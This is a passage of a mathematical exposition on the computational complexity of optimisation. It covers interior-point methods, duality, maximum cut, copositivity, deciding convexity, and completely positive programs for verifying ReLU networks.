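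Solvers commonly use interior-point methods instead, which add to the objective a barrier term that goes to infinity at the edge of the feasible set. To minimise x subject to x ≥ 0, for example, an interior-point method minimises ηx − ln x, whose minimum is at x = 1/η, and raises η step by step so that this point approaches 0. For a semidefinite program, the barrier is −ln det X. Since det X is the product of the eigenvalues of X, the barrier goes to infinity as any eigenvalue falls to zero.

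de Klerk and Vallentin (2015), in *On the Turing model complexity of interior point methods for semidefinite programming*, analyse a version that alternates two operations. It takes one Newton step, which jumps to the minimum of a local quadratic approximation, and then multiplies η by 1 + 1/(8√n), where X is an n × n matrix. For n = 100 this raises η by 1.25% each time. The number of iterations needed for accuracy ε grows only like √n · ln(n/ε).

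*Semidefinite programs for completely bounded norms* (2009) describes interior-point methods as significantly faster than the ellipsoid method in practice, but notes that nobody had proved they run in polynomial time when running time is measured in bit operations. The numbers could get longer at every step. De Klerk and Vallentin later proved a polynomial bound for a method that rounds the current matrix after each iteration, accurately enough that the next Newton step still works.

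### Conditions on semidefinite programs

The polynomial-time theorem for semidefinite programs, which Grötschel, Lovász and Schrijver first proved with the ellipsoid method, is weaker than the one for linear programs. The algorithm needs a feasible matrix X₀ and two radii, r and R, as input. Within the space of matrices that satisfy the linear equations, the ball of radius r around X₀ must lie inside the feasible set, and the ball of radius R around X₀ must contain it. The algorithm returns a feasible matrix whose value is within ε of the optimum, in time polynomial in the input size, log(R/r) and log(1/ε).

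An example by Khachiyan shows why some such condition is needed. Consider the constraints

x₁ ≥ x₂², x₂ ≥ x₃², …, xₘ₋₁ ≥ xₘ², xₘ ≥ 2.

Each quadratic constraint is a two-by-two semidefinite condition like the one above, so the whole system is a short semidefinite program. Yet x₁ must be at least 2^(2^(m−1)), so writing down a solution in binary takes time exponential in m. With m = 31, x₁ has more than a billion binary digits. Pataki and Touzov prove that, after a linear change of variables, every strictly feasible semidefinite program shows a milder form of this growth, to a degree that depends on a parameter of a related dual problem. They also describe this growth as the main obstacle to settling whether a polynomial-time algorithm can decide if a semidefinite program has any feasible point, a question that was still open in 2021.

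Long solutions also occur in applications. One way to prove that a polynomial is never negative is to write it as a sum of squares, and a semidefinite program can search for such a proof. Ryan O'Donnell found an example in which every low-degree proof needs exponentially many bits. This refuted the claim, made in many papers, that the ellipsoid method finds a low-degree proof in polynomial time whenever one exists. *On the Bit Complexity of Sum-of-Squares Proofs* (Raghavendra and Weitz, 2017) gives a condition that rules out such examples and shows that several common applications satisfy it.

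### Duality gives short proofs of bounds

A linear program's optimal value always has a short proof, which anyone can check without trusting the solver. Suppose the claim is that the triangle network outputs at least 1.4 whenever x₁ ≤ 0.2 and x₂ ≥ 0.9. Three of the constraints in the epigraph form of g are

t₁₂ ≥ x₂ − x₁, t₂₃ ≥ x₂ − x₃, t₁₃ ≥ x₃ − x₁.

Adding these inequalities gives t₁₂ + t₂₃ + t₁₃ ≥ 2x₂ − 2x₁ ≥ 1.8 − 0.4 = 1.4, which proves the claim. The bound is exact, because g(0.2, 0.9, 0.5) = 1.4.

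The same method works for any linear program of the form above. Multiply each constraint by a number yᵢ ≥ 0 and add the results. If the multipliers satisfy Aᵀy = c, the left-hand side of the sum is the objective, and so

c · x = y · Ax ≥ y · b for every feasible x.

The multipliers that give the best bound solve another linear program, the dual: maximise b · y subject to Aᵀy = c and y ≥ 0. In *Duality and Complexity Issues in Global Optimization*, Pardalos (2021) states the general principle behind this bound, weak duality. If f(x) ≤ g(y) for all permitted x and y, then the maximum of f is at most the minimum of g.

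For linear programs with an optimal solution x*, the best bound always equals the optimum. Let the aᵢ be the rows of A whose constraints hold with equality at x*. The combinations of these rows with nonnegative multipliers form a closed convex set. If c were outside this set, a hyperplane would separate it from c, so some direction d would have aᵢ · d ≥ 0 for all these rows but c · d < 0. A small step from x* along d would then satisfy every constraint and lower the objective, contradicting the optimality of x*. So c is a combination Σ yᵢaᵢ with every yᵢ ≥ 0. Setting the remaining multipliers to zero gives y · b = Σ yᵢ(aᵢ · x*) = c · x*.

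Semidefinite programs also have duals that give valid bounds. De Klerk and Vallentin note that mathematicians have used them in computer-assisted proofs, for example about sphere packings. Mathematicians usually solve the dual in floating-point arithmetic and then prove that the result is feasible, which can be cumbersome.

### Maximum cut

For a general graph with n vertices, the sum g(x) of |xᵢ − xⱼ| over all edges reaches its maximum over the cube [0, 1]ⁿ at a corner, so maximising g is the NP-hard maximum-cut problem. The earlier proof of this moved one input at a time to 0 or 1. Another proof, for any convex function f on the cube, uses averages. Given a point x, choose a random corner by setting coordinate i to 1 with probability xᵢ and to 0 otherwise, independently for each i. The average of these corners is x, so x is a weighted average of corners, with the probabilities as weights.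 Repeated use of the chord inequality then gives

f(x) ≤ the weighted average of f over the corners ≤ the largest value of f at a corner.

For the triangle network, g is 0 at the centre of the cube. It is 2 at six of the eight corners and 0 at the other two, so the average over the corners is 1.5 and the maximum is 2.

The average also shows that a cut containing at least half of the edges is easy to find, although finding the exact maximum is NP-hard. With every xᵢ = ½, the random corner cuts each edge with probability ½, so it cuts half of the edges on average, and some corner must cut at least that many.

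At the corners of the box, (xᵢ − xⱼ)² equals |xᵢ − xⱼ|, so replacing the absolute values with squares gives a convex quadratic function with the same maximum. Maximising a convex quadratic over a box is therefore NP-hard, although minimising it over the same box takes polynomial time. *Two-Stage Mixed-Integer Quadratic Programming in Polynomial Time* (2026) uses xᵢ + xⱼ − 2xᵢxⱼ instead. This expression is not convex, but it is linear in each variable separately, so a maximum still occurs at a corner.

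A cut with k edges is a short proof that the maximum is at least k, but no known kind of short proof works for every graph to show that the maximum is at most k. If such proofs always existed, NP would equal coNP, which most researchers doubt. Linear programs have short proofs of both kinds, since a feasible point bounds the optimum from one side and dual multipliers bound it from the other.

Maximum cut is NP-hard, so unless P = NP, every polynomial-time algorithm for it fails on infinitely many graphs. If an algorithm failed on only finitely many, storing the answers for those graphs would fix it. But the reduction does not show that the graphs on which an algorithm fails are typical. For the square, and for any other graph whose vertices split into two groups with no edge inside either group, the maximum cut contains every edge and a simple search finds it.

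### Quadratic programs with one negative eigenvalue

Written as a minimisation, the quadratic form of maximum cut has n − 1 negative eigenvalues if the graph is connected. For the triangle they are −3 and −3, and the third eigenvalue is 0. Sartaj Sahni had already proved in 1974 that quadratic programming is NP-hard when all n eigenvalues are negative. *Two-Stage Mixed-Integer Quadratic Programming in Polynomial Time* gives essentially his reduction, which starts from the problem of deciding whether some of the positive integers a₁, …, aₙ add up to β:

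minimise Σ (yⱼ − yⱼ²) subject to Σ aⱼyⱼ = β and 0 ≤ yⱼ ≤ 1.

Each term of the objective is zero when yⱼ is 0 or 1 and positive in between, so the minimum is 0 exactly when some subset of the integers sums to β. For the integers 3, 5 and 7, the minimum is 0 when β = 10, because 3 + 7 = 10. When β = 9, no subset has that sum, and the minimum is 6/49, or about 0.12.

Pardalos and Vavasis (1991) showed in *Quadratic programming with one negative eigenvalue is NP-hard* that minimising a quadratic function under linear constraints is NP-hard even when the function curves downward in only one direction. They reduce from the clique problem, which asks whether a graph has κ vertices that are all joined to one another. Each vertex j gets a variable ξⱼ between 0 and 1, where ξⱼ = 1 means that vertex j is in the clique. The constraints are Σ ξⱼ = κ and ξⱼ + ξₗ ≤ 1 for every pair of vertices j and l not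 joined by an edge. These linear constraints also allow fractional solutions, which the objective must penalise using only one negative square.

The objective is z − x², where

- x = Σ 4ʲξⱼ,
- z = Σ 4²ʲξⱼ + 2 Σ 4ʲ⁺ˡηⱼₗ, with the second sum over pairs j < l,
- ηⱼₗ ≥ 0 and ηⱼₗ ≥ ξⱼ + ξₗ − 1.

If every ξⱼ is 0 or 1, then ξⱼ² = ξⱼ and the smallest permitted ηⱼₗ is ξⱼξₗ, so z can equal x², which makes the objective 0. Pardalos and Vavasis prove that the objective is never negative and that its minimum is 0 exactly when the graph has a clique of size κ.

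The unequal powers of 4 used as weights prevent the terms of the objective from cancelling to 0 at a fractional solution. With two vertices and ξ = (½, ½), x is 2 + 8 = 10 and the smallest z is 8 + 128 = 136, so the objective is 36. If all the weights were 1, x and z would both be 1 at the same point, and the objective would be 0.

Approximate answers are easier to compute when few eigenvalues are negative. *Rational Jacobi Rotations and the Complexity of Approximating Mixed Integer Quadratic Programming* (Del Pia, 2026) gives an approximation algorithm for any fixed number of negative eigenvalues. The algorithm runs in time polynomial in the input size and 1/ε, and its error is at most ε times the difference between the largest and smallest values of the objective on the feasible set. It divides the feasible set into pieces, replaces the downward-curving terms on each piece with linear lower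 bounds, and solves the resulting convex problems.

For convex problems the time grows with log(1/ε), so each further digit of accuracy adds a similar amount of work, whereas in Del Pia's bound it multiplies the work. He notes that, unless P = NP, no algorithm can run in time polynomial in the number of digits of ε, even with one negative eigenvalue. If the number of negative eigenvalues is unlimited, approximation to within ε is also NP-hard.

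### Testing whether a point is a local minimum

Even recognising a local minimum can be NP-hard, as Katta Murty and Santosh Kabadi proved in 1987 using copositive matrices. A symmetric matrix Q is copositive if xᵀQx ≥ 0 for every x with no negative entries. A positive semidefinite matrix satisfies this inequality for all x, so it is always copositive, but a copositive matrix need not be positive semidefinite. For example, the matrix with rows (0, 1) and (1, 0) gives xᵀQx = 2x₁x₂, which is nonnegative when x₁ and x₂ are both nonnegative, but negative at (1, −1).

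The matrix Q is copositive exactly when the origin is a local minimum of xᵀQx subject to x ≥ 0. If Q is copositive, xᵀQx is never negative for x ≥ 0, so its value of 0 at the origin is the lowest possible. If Q is not copositive, some x ≥ 0 has xᵀQx < 0. The point δx then has value δ²xᵀQx, which is negative for every δ > 0, so points arbitrarily close to the origin have lower values than the origin does.

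Ahmadi and Zhang (2020), in *On the Complexity of Finding a Local Minimizer of a Quadratic Function over a Polytope*, explain a way to link copositivity to graphs. A stable set is a set of vertices with no edge between any two of them, and deciding whether a graph has one of a given size is NP-hard. Let A be the adjacency matrix, with 1 for each pair of joined vertices and 0 elsewhere. Let I be the identity matrix and J the matrix of all ones. For any k > 0, the matrix

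M = k(A + I) − J

is copositive exactly when the largest stable set has at most k vertices. This follows from a 1965 theorem of Motzkin and Straus, which in this setting states that the minimum of xᵀ(A + I)x over nonnegative x with entries summing to 1 is one divided by the size of the largest stable set.

For the triangle, A + I = J, so xᵀMx = (k − 1)(x₁ + x₂ + x₃)². This is nonnegative for all x exactly when k ≥ 1, which matches the size of the largest stable set, a single vertex. Removing the edge between vertices 1 and 3 makes {1, 3} a stable set. With k = 1.5, the point x = (½, 0, ½) now gives xᵀMx = 1.5 × ½ − 1 = −0.25, so M is no longer copositive.

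Some matrices are easy to test for copositivity. *A Study of Piecewise Linear-Quadratic Programs* (2017) shows that if Q has only one negative eigenvalue, and its eigenvalues and eigenvectors are known, solving two convex quadratic programs determines whether Q is copositive. The copositive matrices form a convex set because each inequality xᵀQx ≥ 0 is linear in the entries of Q. As a result, some convex problems are NP-hard too, including completely positive programs.

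### Finding a local minimum

Finding a local minimum may be easy even when testing a given point is hard, because an algorithm might find a different point that is easy to verify. Ahmadi and Zhang give the example 2x₁x₂ − 2x₂² on x ≥ 0. The origin is not a local minimum, but (1, 0) is, because the function equals 2x₂(x₁ − x₂), which is nonnegative near that point. Pardalos and Vavasis asked in 1992 whether finding some local minimum of a quadratic function is tractable when the feasible set is bounded, which guarantees that a local minimum exists.

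Ahmadi and Zhang answered this question by proving that, for any constant c ≥ 0, no polynomial-time algorithm can find a point within Euclidean distance cⁿ of a local minimum for every quadratic function of n variables over a polytope (a bounded set defined by linear inequalities), unless P = NP. Setting c = 0 requires finding a local minimum exactly. With c = 2 and n = 50, the allowed distance is about 10¹⁵.

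Their proof constructs problems whose local minima are either all at the origin or all very far from it. To decide whether a graph has a stable set of size r, set k = r − 0.5 and minimise

xᵀMx subject to x ≥ 0 and Σ xᵢ ≤ S,

where S is 3cⁿ√n rounded up.

Suppose first that every stable set has fewer than k vertices. Then xᵀMx is positive at every feasible point except the origin. Moving from any such point towards the origin lowers the value, so the origin is the only local minimum.

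Now suppose that some stable set has more than k vertices. The objective then takes negative values arbitrarily close to the origin, so the origin is not a local minimum. Suppose some other point x were a local minimum with Σ xᵢ < S. Its positive coordinates could all move slightly in either direction, so the slope along each of them would be zero, which makes xᵀMx = 0. The submatrix of M for those coordinates would also have to be positive semidefinite, and hence copositive, so no stable set among the corresponding vertices could have more than k members. Because k is not a whole number, the largest would have fewer than k, which would make xᵀMx positive, a contradiction. Every local minimum therefore has Σ xᵢ = S, which places it at least 3cⁿ from the origin. Any point within cⁿ of a local minimum is therefore enough to determine whether the stable set exists.

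The triangle has no stable set of size 2. When r = 2, k is 1.5 and the objective is 0.5(x₁ + x₂ + x₃)², whose only local minimum is the origin. When r = 1, the objective is −0.5(x₁ + x₂ + x₃)², and every local minimum has Σ xᵢ = S.

The proof does not show how hard it is to find a point that satisfies the usual first-order conditions for a constrained minimum, because the origin always satisfies them in these problems. It also does not rule out finding local minima in polynomial time for special classes of problems. Ahmadi and Zhang mention that Moré and Vavasis can do this for a class of concave problems with a single budget constraint, even though finding the global minimum is NP-hard.

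They also suggest that any efficient heuristic for local minima must fail on a "significant portion" of instances, and refer to a more formal result in complexity theory. The phrase "significant portion" is easy to misread, because a very large number of failures can still be a tiny fraction of all inputs. For example, a method that fails on 2⁵⁰ of the 2¹⁰⁰ inputs of length 100 fails on about one in 10¹⁵.

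Zhang (2020), in *Complexity Aspects of Fundamental Questions in Polynomial Optimization*, classifies the two problems, testing a given point and deciding whether a local minimum exists, by the degree of the polynomials involved:

| Degree of the objective | No constraints | Linear constraints | Constraints of degree 2 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | P | P | NP-hard |
| 2 | P | NP-hard | NP-hard |
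| 3 | testing in P, existence by semidefinite programs | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| 4 or more | NP-hard | NP-hard | NP-hard |

Solving a polynomial number of semidefinite programs is enough to decide whether an unconstrained cubic polynomial has a local minimum, and to find one if it does. This is slightly weaker than membership in P, because semidefinite programs are known to be exactly solvable in polynomial time only under certain conditions.

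### Deciding whether a polynomial is convex

Convex problems are much easier to solve, so it helps to know whether a given formula is convex. For polynomials, this is simple to decide up to degree 3. Linear functions are always convex, a quadratic is convex exactly when its matrix is positive semidefinite, and a polynomial of odd degree 3 or higher is never convex. In *NP-hardness of Deciding Convexity of Quartic Polynomials and Related Problems*, Ahmadi, Olshevsky and colleagues (2010) proved that deciding convexity is NP-hard for polynomials of degree 4, which answered a question from Naum Shor that had been open since 1992. The problem stays NP-hard even when the coefficients are small whole numbers.

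They reduce from biquadratic forms, which are polynomials b(x; y) that are quadratic in x for fixed y and quadratic in y for fixed x. Deciding whether such a form is ever negative is NP-hard, by a reduction from stable sets that also uses the theorem of Motzkin and Straus. A smooth function is convex exactly when its matrix of second derivatives is positive semidefinite everywhere, so the reduction needs a polynomial whose second derivatives encode the sign of b. Ahmadi and colleagues use

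f(x, y) = b(x; y) + K(Σ xᵢ⁴ + Σ yᵢ⁴ + Σ xᵢ²xⱼ² + Σ yᵢ²yⱼ²),

where the last two sums are over pairs i < j, and K is a constant computed from n and the coefficients of b. They prove that f is convex exactly when b is never negative.

If b(x; y) < 0 for some x and y, then f is not convex, because its second derivative at the point (x, 0) in the direction (0, y) is 2b(x; y). The added terms don't affect this value because they have no curvature in that direction at that point. The converse, that f is convex if b is never negative, requires K to be large enough for the added terms to outweigh the mixed second derivatives of b, which could otherwise make f nonconvex.

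With one x variable and one y variable, the form b = x²y² gives f = x²y² + 2x⁴ + 2y⁴, which is convex. The form b = −x²y² gives f = −x²y² + 2x⁴ + 2y⁴, which is positive everywhere except at the origin but is not convex, because its second derivative in the y direction is −2 at (1, 0).

As with maximum cut, the theorem does not rule out tests that work on many inputs. One test uses a single semidefinite program to look for a way of writing the second derivatives as a sum of squares, which would prove convexity. Ahmadi and Parrilo had already found a convex polynomial for which this test fails. Modelling software such as CVX uses a simpler test, which checks whether the given formula can be built from a list of functions known to be convex using rules that preserve convexity, so it never accepts a nonconvex polynomial but rejects some convex ones.

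## Convex problems that are hard and nonconvex problems that are easy

In *Lagrange Multipliers and Optimality*, Rockafellar (1993) wrote that "the great watershed in optimization" separates convex problems from nonconvex ones, not linear from nonlinear ones. This is a good guide in practice, but some convex problems are NP-hard, including one equivalent to verifying a ReLU network, and some nonconvex problems have fast algorithms.

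In his lecture notes *Basic Issues in Lagrangian Optimization*, Rockafellar bases the division between convex and nonconvex problems on the fact that every local minimum of a convex problem is global. This fact doesn't determine how long it takes to find a minimum, or even a feasible point. For nonconvex problems, solvers that split the problem into cases can prove that an answer is globally optimal, although they may need exponential time. Rockafellar therefore goes too far when he writes that without convexity there is "virtually no way" to be sure of a global optimum, on the grounds that global methods more or less amount to random search.

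### Every continuous problem on a compact set has a convex form

Let f be a continuous function on a compact set X, meaning one that is bounded and contains its boundary. Neither f nor X has to be convex. The minimum of f over X equals the smallest t among all points (x, t) in the convex hull of the epigraph of f.

To prove this, we first show that no point of the hull has t < m. Every point of the epigraph has t ≥ m, and the points with t ≥ m form a half-space. A half-space is convex, so it contains the hull of the epigraph too. The hull also contains (x*, m) for any minimiser x*, so the minimum of t over the hull is m. The proof uses continuity and compactness only to guarantee that a minimiser exists.

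The new problem minimises a linear function, t, over a convex set. The two-valley function v(x) = min{|x + 1|, |x − 1| + 0.5}, on the interval from −2 to 2, is again an example. The lower edge of the hull, called the convex envelope of v, follows v from x = −2 to −1, runs straight from (−1, 0) to (1, 0.5), and follows v again up to x = 2. A method that starts at x = 2 and moves downhill along the envelope passes the local minimum of v at x = 1 and stops at the global minimum at x = −1.

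The objective has to be linear before one replaces the feasible set with its convex hull. *Concave tents* (2024) notes that with a nonlinear objective, even a convex one, minimising over the hull generally gives only a lower bound on the true minimum. For example, the minimum of |x − 0.5| over the points of [−2, 2] with |x| ≥ 1 is 0.5, but the hull of those points is all of [−2, 2], where the minimum is 0.

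Verifying the triangle network requires a maximum, so the set to convexify is the hypograph of g. Its hull consists of the points (x, t) with x in the cube and

t ≤ 2, t ≤ 2(x₁ + x₂ + x₃), t ≤ 2(3 − x₁ − x₂ − x₃).

Maximising t is now a linear program, and it gives the correct answer, 2. But the first inequality, t ≤ 2, already contains that answer, and we could write it down only because we knew the largest value of g at a corner. For a general graph, any complete description of the hull must imply t ≤ k, where k is the size of the maximum cut. *Tutorials on Advanced Optimization Methods* (2020) notes that the usual obstacle is that convex hulls are, in general, hard to write down.

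### Separation and optimisation are equally hard

An algorithm can work with a convex set without a full list of its inequalities. It needs only a separation procedure, which takes a point and either confirms that the point is in the set or returns a hyperplane separating the point from the set.

One eigenvalue computation is enough to check whether a symmetric matrix X is positive semidefinite and, if it isn't, to find an inequality that separates it from the set of matrices that are. If X is not in the set, it has an eigenvector v with a negative eigenvalue, so the inequality vᵀYv ≥ 0 holds for every Y in the set but fails for Y = X.

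Separating a point from the cut polytope of a graph is much harder. Each cut corresponds to a list with one entry per edge, which is 1 if the cut contains the edge and 0 otherwise. The cut polytope is the convex hull of these lists. For the triangle, the lists are (0, 0, 0), (1, 1, 0), (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1), and their hull is a tetrahedron. The point (1, 1, 1), which corresponds to the loose bound of 3 on g, lies outside the tetrahedron, and the inequality y₁₂ + y₂₃ + y₁₃ ≤ 2 separates it from the tetrahedron.

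Grötschel, Lovász and Schrijver (1981), in *The Ellipsoid Method and Its Consequences in Combinatorial Optimization*, used the ellipsoid method to obtain polynomial-time algorithms for combinatorial problems. The general principle is an equivalence: for a family of compact convex sets, a polynomial-time algorithm for separation exists exactly when one exists for maximising linear functions. It holds under these conditions:

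- The algorithm knows a radius R such that the ball of radius R around the origin contains the set K.
- Both problems tolerate an error ε. The optimiser may return a point within ε of K, and its value may be up to ε below the best value among points at least ε inside K.
- If no point lies that far inside K, the optimiser may report this instead.

For polytopes whose inequalities have coefficients of bounded length, the equivalence also holds without errors.

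The ellipsoid method gives one direction, from separation to optimisation, because the separation procedure supplies every cut the method needs from the constraints. The number of steps does not depend on how many inequalities define K.

Conversely, an algorithm that maximises linear functions over K can be used to separate points from K, though this is less obvious. Suppose the origin is in the interior of K, and let K* be the set of all vectors d with d · x ≤ 1 for every x in K. To separate a given vector d from K*, the algorithm maximises d · x over K. If the maximum exceeds 1, the maximiser x gives an inequality, d · x ≤ 1, that this d violates and every member of K* satisfies. The ellipsoid method can therefore maximise linear functions over K*. To separate a point y from K, it maximises d · y over all d in K*. If the maximum exceeds 1, the maximising d gives a hyperplane between y and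 K. Otherwise, y is in K.

A procedure that only tests whether a point is in K is also enough if the algorithm is given a point well inside K and how far inside it is. Without such a point, the search can take too long. For example, if K is an interval of length 2 somewhere between −R and R, about R tests could all return "no", and that number is exponential in the number of digits of R.

The equivalence between separation and linear optimisation also means that if one is hard, so is the other. Maximum cut is linear maximisation over the cut polytope, so no polynomial-time algorithm can separate points from cut polytopes unless P = NP. *Complexity of the positive semidefinite matrix completion problem with a rank constraint* (2012) notes that even testing whether a point is in the cut polytope is NP-complete.

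### ReLU verification as an exact convex program

A symmetric matrix is completely positive if it is a sum of matrices xxᵀ, where each vector x has no negative entries. Sums and positive multiples of completely positive matrices are also completely positive, so these matrices form a convex cone. A completely positive program minimises a linear function of a matrix in this cone, subject to linear equations. A semidefinite program is the same except that the vectors x may have negative entries, since the sums of xxᵀ with arbitrary x are the positive semidefinite matrices.

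Brown, Schmerling and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified View of SDP-based Neural Network Verification through Completely Positive Programming*, write ReLU verification exactly in this form. They represent each neuron by two nonnegative numbers, its output λ⁺ and the amount λ⁻ by which the output exceeds the input, so the input is λ⁺ − λ⁻. A neuron with input 3 has the state (3, 0), and one with input −2 has the state (0, 2). Because both numbers are nonnegative, the equation λ⁺λ⁻ = 0 describes ReLU exactly. These equations, one per neuron, are the only nonconvex constraints in the problem.

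For a single neuron, the next step is to replace the two numbers by the completely positive matrix with rows

(A, C, λ⁺), (C, B, λ⁻), (λ⁺, λ⁻, 1),

where A, B and C stand for the products (λ⁺)², (λ⁻)² and λ⁺λ⁻. The ReLU condition becomes C = 0, which is linear.

Complete positivity makes this linear condition as strong as the original. The matrix is a sum of terms built from vectors (pₖ, qₖ, wₖ) with no negative entries, so C = Σ pₖqₖ. No term can be negative, so if C = 0, then pₖqₖ = 0 for every k. Dividing the kth vector by wₖ gives a valid state of the neuron, (pₖ/wₖ, qₖ/wₖ). Because the matrix has a 1 in its corner, the wₖ² sum to 1, so the matrix is a weighted average of valid states, with weights wₖ².

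For example, mixing the states for inputs 3 and −2 equally gives the matrix with rows (4.5, 0, 1.5), (0, 2, 1) and (1.5, 1, 1). The averages, λ⁺ = 1.5 and λ⁻ = 1, are not a valid state, because they correspond to an input of 1.5 − 1 = 0.5, for which the neuron outputs 0.5 rather than 1.5. Allowing such mixtures cannot change the optimum, because the objective is linear. The value of a mixture is therefore an average of the values of its states, which is never lower than the lowest of them.

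The program for a whole network uses one large matrix. For the triangle network, this matrix has 27 rows: 20 for the three inputs, six neurons and one output (two rows each), six for the faces of the cube, and one for the constant 1.

The equations that link one layer to the next must hold in every state, not just on average. So Brown and colleagues impose each equation a · λ = b twice, once as it stands and once squared, with matrix entries replacing the products λᵢλⱼ. The first equation fixes the mean of a · λ at b, and the second fixes the mean of its square at b². The variance is then zero, so a · λ equals b in every state.

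Brown and colleagues use a 2009 theorem by Samuel Burer to conclude that the convex program has the same optimum as the original problem. The theorem requires bounded neuron values, which a bounded input region guarantees. If the values were unbounded, some vectors with wₖ = 0 could change the matrix without belonging to any state. *A Geometrical Analysis of a Class of Nonconvex Conic Programs* (2019) characterises more generally when replacing a nonconvex cone with its convex hull leaves the optimum unchanged.

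### Why the program is still NP-hard

The completely positive program is convex, exact and only polynomially larger than the network. Since verification is NP-hard, so is solving the program. Brown and colleagues point out that all of the difficulty is in the cone constraint, because everything else is linear. *On Completely Positive and Semidefinite Programs for Moment Bounds* (2026) notes that testing whether a matrix is completely positive is NP-hard. Whether this test is even in NP is an open question, according to *Demystifying the characterization of SDP matrices in mathematical programming* (2022).

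A convex problem can be hard even with only one variable. The matrix k(A + I) − J, which linked copositivity to stable sets in the hardness proofs for local minima, is copositive exactly when k is at least the size of the largest stable set. Minimising k subject to this condition is therefore a copositive program that computes that size, an approach *Computational complexity of sum-of-squares bounds for copositive programs* (2025) credits to de Klerk and Pasechnik. The feasible set is a half-line, which is convex, but finding its endpoint is NP-hard.

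Replacing the completely positive cone with the larger cone of doubly nonnegative matrices, which are positive semidefinite and have no negative entries, makes the program tractable. Every completely positive matrix has both properties, so the optimum over the larger cone bounds the true optimum, and it can be found by semidefinite programming. The two cones are the same for matrices with up to four rows, so the bound is exact for a single neuron on its own.

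The cones differ for matrices with five or more rows. Suppose five indices are arranged in a ring, and X has 1 on the diagonal, 0.6 for neighbouring pairs and 0 for all other pairs. The smallest eigenvalue of X is about 0.03, so X is doubly nonnegative. If X were also completely positive, it would be a sum of matrices xxᵀ with no negative entries in any x. Because of the zeros in X, each x could have positive entries in at most two neighbouring positions i and j, and xᵢ² + xⱼ² ≥ 2xᵢxⱼ. Summing this inequality over all the vectors shows that the diagonal of X would sum to at least twice the total for the five neighbouring pairs, or 2 × 5 × 0.6 = 6. The diagonal sums to 5, so X is not completely positive.

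The larger cone weakens the ReLU conditions, which are the zeros in the verification program, in the same way. The vectors may now have negative entries, so positive and negative terms can cancel to make Σ pₖqₖ zero even though individual vectors are not valid states. Each vector still satisfies the layer equations, because the variance argument does not depend on signs, but inequalities such as the input limits hold only on average.

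Brown and colleagues tested the relaxation on 100 random networks with two inputs and ten hidden neurons, and found that it was often exact. When they dropped the condition that the matrix entries be nonnegative, the relative error was typically between 243 and 51,000. These networks are tiny, so the results are weak evidence about larger ones. Some semidefinite programs approximate the completely positive cone more closely, but Brown and colleagues note that these programs scale poorly.

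### Nonconvex problems with fast algorithms

Maximising xᵀQx over all vectors x of length 1 is a nonconvex problem, because a sphere is not a convex set. It is still easy, because it depends only on the squares of the coordinates u₁, …, uₙ of x along the eigenvectors of Q. If λ₁, …, λₙ are the eigenvalues, the objective is λ₁u₁² + … + λₙuₙ² and the constraint is u₁² + … + uₙ² = 1. Both are linear in the squares pᵢ = uᵢ², which only have to be nonnegative. The maximum is therefore the largest eigenvalue, and it is reached when x is a corresponding eigenvector of length 1.

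This is enough to verify the triangle network. At the corners of the cube, g equals (x₁ − x₂)² + (x₂ − x₃)² + (x₁ − x₃)², whose matrix has eigenvalues 3, 3 and 0. This expression depends only on differences, so we can measure x from the centre of the cube, which is at squared distance 3/4 from every corner. So g is at most 3 × 3/4 = 2.25 at the corners. Since g has its maximum at a corner, g ≤ 2.25 on the whole cube, which is below the threshold of 2.7. For the square network, the largest eigenvalue is 4 and the squared distance is 1, so the bound is 4 × 1 = 4, which is the exact maximum.

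Minimising any quadratic function over a ball is also tractable, even with many negative eigenvalues and with local minima that are not global. For example, f(x) = −x² − 0.5x on the interval from −1 to 1 has a local minimum of −0.5 at x = −1 and its global minimum of −1.5 at x = 1. Since x² − 1 ≤ 0 on the interval, adding a positive multiple of it can only lower f:

f(x) ≥ f(x) + 1.25(x² − 1) = 0.25(x − 1)² − 1.5 ≥ −1.5.

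This proves that −1.5 is the minimum. In any dimension, some multiplier makes the sum convex and gives the exact minimum, so an algorithm only has to search for one number. This technique is called Lagrangian relaxation, and Rockafellar warns that it guarantees only a lower bound for nonconvex problems. It is exact here because a single quadratic constraint defines the ball. A box in n dimensions needs n quadratic constraints, one for each coordinate, and minimising a quadratic function over a box is NP-hard.

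Some matrix problems have no bad local minima at all. Suppose we want to approximate the matrix with rows (2, 0) and (0, 1) by a matrix of the form xxᵀ. The sum of the squared errors is

f(x) = (2 − x₁²)² + (1 − x₂²)² + 2x₁²x₂².

This function is not convex, because it equals 1 at (√2, 0) and (−√2, 0) but 5 at their midpoint, the origin. Its only other points with zero gradient are (0, 1) and (0, −1). f equals 4 at both, and a small change in x₁ lowers it, because f(x₁, 1) = 4 − 2x₁² + x₁⁴. The origin is not a local minimum either, so the only local minima are (√2, 0) and (−√2, 0), which are both global.

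The same holds for the best approximation xxᵀ to any positive semidefinite matrix. Every point with zero gradient is either 0 or a scaled eigenvector, and moving towards the leading eigenvector lowers the error unless the point's eigenvalue is already the largest. Rong Ge, Jason Lee and Tengyu Ma proved in 2016 that, with high probability, a version of the problem with missing entries also has no bad local minima. They assume that the matrix has low rank, that enough entries at random positions are known, and that the matrix's weight is not concentrated in a few rows. They also add a penalty on large rows.

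Minimising a ratio of two linear functions, (b₀ + b · x)/(a₀ + a · x) with a positive denominator, is nonconvex too. The ratio becomes linear in the new variables ρ = 1/(a₀ + a · x) and y = ρx. *Convexification Techniques for Fractional Programs* (2023) uses this change of variables to minimise such ratios in polynomial time over any set on which linear functions can be optimised in polynomial time. Adding a linear function to the ratio makes the objective nonlinear in the new variables, and the problem becomes NP-hard even when each variable is just 0 or 1.

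Nonconvex problems with many separate terms and few constraints are easy to solve approximately. Udell and Boyd (2014), in *Bounding Duality Gap for Separable Problems with Linear Constraints*, replace each nonconvex term by its convex envelope and solve the resulting convex problem. The error is at most proportional to the number of linear constraints that can hold with equality at once, however many terms there are. Rockafellar mentions a similar effect in economics, where markets with very many small agents are nearly convex. The error bound helps little with ReLU networks, because each neuron adds its own equality constraint.

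### Convexity with efficient separation

Stated more exactly, Rockafellar's claim is that a convex problem is tractable if it allows efficient separation, its feasible set has a known bound on its size, and small errors are acceptable. *Engineering and Business Applications of Sum of Squares Polynomials* (2019) gives two convex cones that differ in how hard separation is. Testing membership takes polynomial time for the cone of positive semidefinite matrices and is NP-hard for the cone of copositive matrices.

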